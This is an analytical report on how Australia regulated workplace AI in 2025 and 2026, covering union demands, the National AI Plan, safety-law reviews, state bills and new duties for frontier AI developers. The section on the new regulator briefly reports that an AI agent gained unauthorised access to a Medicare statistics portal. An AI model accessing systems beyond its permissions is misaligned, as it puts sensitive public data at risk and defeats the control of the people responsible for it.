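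Chalmers announced the results the next day. Chalmers (2025), in *Press conference, Canberra*, listed making AI a national priority among ten areas of consensus. He also said that ministers would:

- release a plan for AI in the public service
- speed up work on a National AI Capability Plan
- carry out a "gap analysis" of whether existing laws were enough or Australia needed a single AI Act

The third item left the main dispute about legislation for later. Chalmers said people had moved "a little bit closer together" on AI but did not yet have a unanimous view. When discussing skills, he said business and the unions had come closest to agreement on what he thought were recommendations five to ten of the Jobs and Skills Australia study.

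Chalmers did not mention AI Implementation Agreements, a right to refuse AI or an earlier duty to consult. In that sense the employers got what they wanted, though the government had not ruled anything out. At the Business Council of Australia's *Joint press conference with BCA, ACCI, AI Group, COSBOA* (2025), held the same day, only Matthew Addison of the small business council brought up AI in his opening remarks.

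Ministers were warmer towards the unions two weeks later, at an ACTU symposium in Parliament House. The assistant minister said workers must have a say in how employers introduce AI, and that consultation and collective bargaining must cover algorithmic management. He pointed to two immediate steps, the public service plan and the capability plan, but neither obliges a private employer to consult anyone. Tim Ayres, the industry minister, repeated in *Speech at the ACTU Symposium* that he wanted unions "at the top table", and also called for fast adoption of AI.

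The ACTU restated its demands that day, with some changes, in *Unions seizing the opportunities of AI and protecting the fair go* (2025). It still called for consultation before employers introduce AI, agreements with much the same contents, and a national authority, but it did not repeat the funding penalty. Its next agreement on AI was a voluntary framework signed with Microsoft Australia in January 2026, which is not legally binding, according to Dudley-Nicholson in *Unions reach deal with tech giant on AI and workers*.

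### Talks on paying creators

The most widely reported result on AI mainly concerned copyright rather than how employers use AI. The Productivity Commission had raised the possibility of a copyright exception for text and data mining, which could let developers train AI on creative work without permission. The ACTU called this legitimising theft. Late on 20 August, McManus announced a breakthrough with Farquhar, under which the ACTU and the Tech Council would try to develop a model for paying creators.

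The two bodies had only agreed to work on a deal, although some headlines said they had reached one. They announced no rates or method of payment, and an industry association cannot normally commit its members to pay. The Tech Council said it was "hopeful" about training AI in Australia while still protecting creators, according to AdNews' *Unions to negotiate with freebooting AI scrapers*.

Creators' organisations differed on how much the agreement meant. In *Big Tech agreement to 'Stop Creative Theft' a win for media*, the media union MEAA welcomed it as a "long-overdue breakthrough" and looked forward to negotiating payment. Media companies and other creators' representatives pointed to the existing Copyright Act. They had reason to be wary, because a payment scheme could leave creators worse off if it replaced their right to refuse the use of their work.

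The government decided later in 2025 not to introduce the exception. ARIA (2026), the recording industry's association, took this as confirmation that commercial developers must get permission before training on copyright material. The decision strengthened the creators' position more than the talks had, because developers that need permission have a reason to negotiate.

### The Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

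While Comyn was attending the roundtable, his bank, the Commonwealth Bank, reversed a decision to cut 45 customer service jobs. It had announced the cuts in July, saying that a new AI voice bot was reducing the number of calls, and it confirmed the reversal on 21 August. Campbell (2025), in *CBA backs down on AI-induced job cuts*, puts the original announcement at 90 job cuts, of which the bank reversed the 45 in direct banking.

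The bank claimed that the bot had cut calls by 2,000 a week, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*. That would be only about nine calls per working day for each of the 45 jobs, which seems low for full-time call-centre work. But staff told the Finance Sector Union that calls were increasing. Managers were offering overtime and had put team leaders on the phones.

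The union asked for the call figures but, according to the Finance Sector Union's *WIN*, the bank kept refusing to be open about them. The union then took a dispute to the Fair Work Commission. The bank gave way before the commission ruled, with another hearing due on 25 August. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* records that the bank apologised, admitted it had not adequately considered "all relevant business considerations", and let the affected staff choose between staying and taking a voluntary exit payment.

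The case shows that existing law could protect workers more than the unions sometimes implied in their campaign. Job losses are among the effects that trigger consultation on major change, and the union could use the dispute to challenge the bank's reasons. Once the bank accepted that it still needed the roles, it would also have struggled to defend the redundancies as genuine.

But the staff won because the bank had its facts wrong. If the bot had taken over most of their calls, the bank could have consulted them, considered their objections and cut the jobs anyway. The result also depended on the staff being organised and able to see the queues growing. Workers whose employer uses AI to score their performance may have no similar way to tell that the scores are wrong.

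Under an AI Implementation Agreement, the union could have asked for the call figures before the bank announced any cuts, which might have spared 45 people weeks of worry about losing their jobs. A duty to consult earlier could have done the same if it required the bank to hand over the data. An agreement would differ by including a job guarantee, which could have protected the staff even if the bot had worked.

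## The government's response and the AI rules of 2026

At the August roundtable, Chalmers had left open whether Australia needed a single AI Act. The government answered on 2 December 2025, when it released the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025).

### What the National AI Plan changed

Under the plan, existing laws "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks, and each regulator stays responsible for its own field. A new AI Safety Institute would test AI systems, track harms and advise regulators, but the plan gave it no role in enforcing rules. The law firm MinterEllison, in its briefing *Australia introduces a national AI plan*, said this meant no stand-alone AI Act and no mandatory guardrails. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, called it "a major reversal".

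The reversal also meant that the high-risk label the House committee wanted would carry no duties, because there would be no guardrails to impose them. The government instead offered guidance with six essential practices for adopting AI, which employers can ignore without penalty.

The department's language was much more generous to workers. It wrote that workers' voices and union engagement must guide decisions about technology. It also said employers should consult staff meaningfully, including on the design of AI systems, and be open about how algorithmic tools manage performance and what data they use. The government undertook to ensure that workers' rights were "fit for purpose", but did not name any right it would add. Its more specific commitments were to work with unions and employers and to analyse workplace relations laws.

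The ACTU welcomed the plan, as IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap* reports, even though it had campaigned for an AI Act. It urged the government to use existing laws to hold big technology companies accountable. The plan's language alarmed the opposition. O'Brien, Hawke and Kennedy (2025), in *TIM AYRES' EARLY CHRISTMAS PRESENT FOR THE UNIONS*, said the plan was written "by unions, for unions" and signalled a bigger role for them in workplaces. The plan may eventually lead to that, but its release did not change employers' legal duties.

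### The reply to the House committee

The Australian Government replied to the House inquiry in March 2026, thirteen months after the committee reported. It arranged the reply by theme and did not accept or reject the recommendations individually. Each part opens with a list of the recommendations it addresses. The first recommendation appears only in the list for the part on safety, alongside eighteen others, and the government did not mention the high-risk class or the mandatory guardrails. It never formally rejected the class, but after the December plan it had in effect done so.

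The government reasoned that the Fair Work Act and WHS laws already cover the issues the committee raised. These laws are "technologically neutral", meaning they regulate what an employer does, whatever tools it uses. An employer that dismisses someone on the advice of software therefore cannot shift liability to the software.

Technology-neutral laws are a good answer on liability, and they also cover simple scoring formulas that an AI category might miss. They work less well when the people affected don't know what happened. On transparency, the government answered that WHS laws require employers to consult workers where AI creates risks to health and safety. That doesn't help a job applicant rejected by software, because the applicant is not yet a worker and the harm is probably not a safety risk.

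The government came close to the ACTU's argument on consultation. It called for "early, genuine and ongoing consultation" and cited OECD case studies in which worker consultation was often credited as an important factor in successful AI projects. These case studies cannot show how the projects would have gone without consultation, but they are better support than the unnamed research the ACTU relied on in 2025. The government then pointed to the existing duties, which require consultation on major change only after a definite decision. It did not explain how those duties would lead to early consultation.

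| House committee's recommendation | Government's reply in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Class employment AI as high-risk and apply the guardrails | No commitment; existing laws are the foundation |
| Make employers liable for decisions made with AI and ADM | They are already accountable |
| Tell workers about these systems and explain decisions | No new right; WHS consultation applies where there are safety risks |
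| Consult before, during and after introducing technology | Supports early consultation but relies on existing duties, guidance and bargaining |
| Limit surveillance and the use of worker data | Points to WHS and state laws; privacy reform still under consideration |
| Write a WHS code of practice on AI and ADM | No commitment to a code; a review of WHS laws would consider AI |

The government was more specific about its own workforce. A new committee would strengthen oversight of "higher-risk" AI uses in the public service, and the Australian Public Service Commission was working with unions on advice about consulting staff over AI-related change. The government was therefore willing to sort AI uses by risk as an employer. It hoped private employers would follow its example and that its contract terms would make suppliers more open about using AI.

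### The department's analysis and the tripartite talks

Much of the reply described work still in progress. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations was analysing whether workplace laws adequately address the risks of AI. A parliamentary committee was examining the National Employment Standards, the minimum conditions in the Fair Work Act. Safe Work Australia was reviewing the model WHS laws, and only this review had a deadline.

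The employment minister, Amanda Rishworth, sounded less sure of existing law in a speech a few weeks later, in late April. She said there was "a live question" about whether workplace institutions and laws were ready for widespread AI. She called her department's work a gap analysis and promised to discuss possible responses with unions and employers.

Those discussions would take place in the AI Employment and Workplaces Forum, a tripartite body of government, unions and employers. Rishworth chairs the forum, which replaced a lower-level working group. It hosts discussions and informs policy, according to the Australian Government's directory entry, *AI Employment and Workplaces Forum*. HCAMag's *Government moves to rein in workplace AI* overstated the forum's powers when it described its job as setting guardrails. Rishworth also ruled out the outcome business groups had feared most, saying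 that tripartism "does not, and should not, involve a right of veto".

The forum's members had agreed to write best-practice guidance on adopting AI by the time Rishworth addressed an Australian Industry Group conference, some time after 21 August. Innes Willox, who had called the ACTU's 2025 plan a stalking horse for union power, was taking part. This outcome is close to what employer groups had wanted, because they help to describe good practice and unions gain no new power to hold up a project.

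There is a reasonable case for starting with guidance, because AI products change quickly and the forum can revise advice more easily than Parliament can amend an Act. The industry department had also found that businesses were often unsure about their liability when adopting AI, and practical advice could help with that. But guidance mostly helps employers who already want to consult, and the ACTU's complaint was about employers who don't and can undercut those who do.

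The government had already gone beyond neutral law for one kind of algorithmic management. Rishworth said that since 2025 gig workers have had a right to a fair process before a platform cuts them off, including having a human consider the decision. An ordinary employee who loses shifts because of a software-generated score has no equivalent right to human review, and the government did not explain why the two cases should differ.

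### Conditions on government contracts

The ACTU wanted the government to deny funding to employers without an AI Implementation Agreement. The closest government proposal is the Secure Australian Jobs Framework, which Labor promised in 2022 and was still consulting on in 2026. It would set out what the government expects of its contractors on secure work, fair treatment and good workplace practices.

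Rishworth told the Australian Industry Group that value for money would remain central and that the framework would not make government funding conditional on an enterprise agreement. She did not strictly rule out requiring an AI Implementation Agreement, which is different. But a government that won't require an ordinary workplace agreement is unlikely to require a new and more controversial kind. A milder condition is still possible, such as requiring contractors to consult their staff about AI as part of good workplace practice.

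The framework would also apply to fewer employers. It concerns Commonwealth contracts, while the ACTU's penalty extended to research and development incentives.

### Safety law and surveillance

Safety law was a more promising route for the unions than the rules on major change, because it already covers workloads and stress. Rishworth cited a study in the *Harvard Business Review* that found generative AI tools consistently intensified work instead of reducing it.

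Safe Work Australia had opened its review with a discussion paper in September 2025 and received 118 responses, according to its *Best Practice Review of the model Work Health and Safety laws* (2026). Unions wanted stronger rights to consultation and representation. Businesses wanted laws that were easy to understand and based on each industry's needs, according to the agency's *Model WHS Laws*. These demands can conflict, since a special duty for AI would give employers another rule to learn. But a clear rule on monitoring software might be easier to follow than a general duty to manage psychological risks.

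The final report came out on 19 October 2026. According to the ACTU's *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026), the report called for a national strategy on AI and emerging technologies to address surveillance, work allocation, work intensity and workers' loss of control. It also recommended stronger consultation rights and better enforcement. The ACTU added that unions should be able to take action themselves when a regulator will not prosecute.

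The proposed strategy covers rostering and monitoring, which the House committee had left off its list of high-risk uses. But a strategy does not bind anyone, and the code of practice the committee had asked for would have given employers more definite standards to meet. Even if ministers agree to change the model laws, each state and territory has to change its own laws.

New South Wales took a more direct approach. In late 2025, its government introduced a bill requiring businesses to ensure that software allocating work does not endanger workers' health and safety, for example through excessive workloads or monitoring. The bill also included a power for union officials with entry permits to inspect a system when they suspected a breach. Inspections could help when an employer cannot explain its own rostering software, as in the insurer's case at the House inquiry. Employers worry about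 this sort of power because the systems may hold commercial secrets and customers' data.

In July 2026 Victoria's Labor government floated limits on workplace AI and on surveillance that uses biometrics, such as face or fingerprint scans. iTnews' *Vic Labor moots workplace AI and biometrics surveillance curbs* notes that these limits could also affect how human resources departments use AI. If each state writes its own rules, workers in some states may get protection sooner, but national employers will face rules that vary even more from state to state. Participants in the WHS review were already growing more concerned about differences between jurisdictions.

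In October, the Human Technology Institute proposed a legal fairness test for workplace surveillance and a way to take complaints to the Fair Work Commission. EconoTimes' *Australian Institute Urges Legal Fairness Test for Workplace Surveillance* (2026) reports that the institute was concerned that monitoring data can affect workers' hours, pay and discipline. The test would let the commission consider whether monitoring was justified even if it had not made anyone ill. This is hard to do under safety law.

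### The national standards of July 2026

The federal government turned towards binding AI rules in 2026, but for large data centres rather than employers. On 15 July the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, outlined a national framework that SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call* (2026) describes as addressing the workforce, copyright, education and energy. Data centre operators would have to put as much power into the grid as they use and meet standards for energy and water efficiency, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026). A new Office of AI would coordinate policy and regulation across the government.

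Days later, six ministers and assistant ministers published a list of priorities for AI consumer safety. Carolino (2026), in *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care*, reports that they planned further privacy reforms, a duty on AI companies to build in safety, and a framework for automated decision-making. The framework would regulate federal agencies, not private employers, although it sounds like what the House committee wanted. The ministers left workplace safety to the tripartite forum.

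Unions kept pressing for more. McNamara (2026), in *Worker union criticises ‘uncoordinated, employer and developer-centric’ AI rollout*, reports that the Australian Services Union told Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence that the rollout of AI was "uncoordinated, employer and developer-centric". The union wanted employers to be more open about the changes they expected AI to bring. In September the ACTU's new secretary, Melissa Donnelly, raised a broader concern. Donnelly (2026), in *AI tech pioneers' fears of AI beyond human control*, cited warnings from AI pioneers and called for a licensing regime and an effective regulator.

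### The regulator and the Medicare breach

The government announced an AI regulator in response to a security breach unrelated to employment. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. The government commissioned a rapid review in September, after OpenAI reported the breach. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced mandatory standards for frontier AI companies, which the regulator would enforce.

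The government defines these companies as developers of the most technologically advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). They would have six safety and security duties. As described in Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), the companies would have to:

- allow independent evaluation of their models
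- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
- notify the government rapidly of incidents

Companies that did not comply would face significant penalties. The review had also recommended that the government consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches. At the time of the announcement, the government had not set a date for introducing a bill. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, expected legislation in early 2027 and noted that the size of the civil penalties was still unspecified.

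Some of this resembles the duties that the abandoned guardrails would have placed on developers, which also included testing, security and outside checks. But the 2024 proposals would have covered a small company selling a CV scanner because of what its product was used for. The 2026 proposals place duties on companies whose models are among the most advanced, so they would not cover that seller unless it also built such models.

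The announced duties don't apply to employers that only use AI. They could help employers indirectly, since a model with better security is less likely to leak staff records or act without authority. But an evaluator checking whether a model can break into computer systems won't discover that a retailer's recruitment tool gives women lower scores. That fault might come from the retailer's own hiring data, which the model's developer has never seen.

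Separate privacy amendments that Parliament passed in 2024 also affect some employers. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies when they use personal information in automated decisions that could significantly affect people. A large retailer that uses software to score job applications would probably have to disclose it. This is the closest federal law comes to the disclosure that the House committee wanted, but it is much weaker. The retailer can put a general description in a policy that few applicants read, and it does not have to explain why it rejected anyone. The exemption for employee records probably also excludes many decisions about existing staff.

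The Joint Select Committee published its final report later in November, with more than 40 recommendations. They ranged from payments for copyright holders to a safety regulator, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. The government does not have to adopt them.

### The job cuts of 2026

On the day Albanese announced the regulator, Qantas announced 850 job cuts. In the ACTU's *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation*, the unions said the airline would cut and outsource the jobs as it accelerated its use of AI. They also cited sackings at the banks NAB and ANZ and the design-software company Canva, but gave no figures for these.

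It is hard to tell from this how many jobs AI replaced. Outsourced work has moved to another company, where people may still be doing it. A company may also cut staff to save money while it happens to be investing in AI. The Commonwealth Bank's reversal in 2025 is a reason to be cautious about such claims, whether from unions or employers.

National figures had shown little sign of mass displacement. In April, Rishworth previewed her department's early findings, which compared the labour market before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Young graduates were doing well, and the mix of jobs was not changing faster than usual. Growth had slowed slightly in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as filing clerks and keyboard operators. These findings predate the Qantas announcement, but losses at particular firms can be serious and still not show up in national data, because 850 jobs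 would barely register in a workforce of more than 14 million.

Rishworth quoted a RedBridge poll in which 73% of workers thought AI would be bad for job security. She argued that employers should respond by retraining and redeploying people, and called it "short-sighted" to use AI simply to cut the wage bill. She also cited research from the London School of Economics, in which 93% of workers whose employer had trained them in AI used the tools, compared with just over half of untrained workers. Trained workers reported saving 11 hours a week, and untrained workers 5. Employers may have chosen to train the people with the most use for AI, so training probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

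The new regulator would have no power over job cuts like those at Qantas. Employers planning such cuts must follow the existing rules on consultation, redundancy and notifying the government, whether or not AI is the reason. The ACTU congratulated Albanese on the regulator, but said in the same statement that workers' rights must also cover companies' use of AI to cut jobs, intensify work and make jobs worse.
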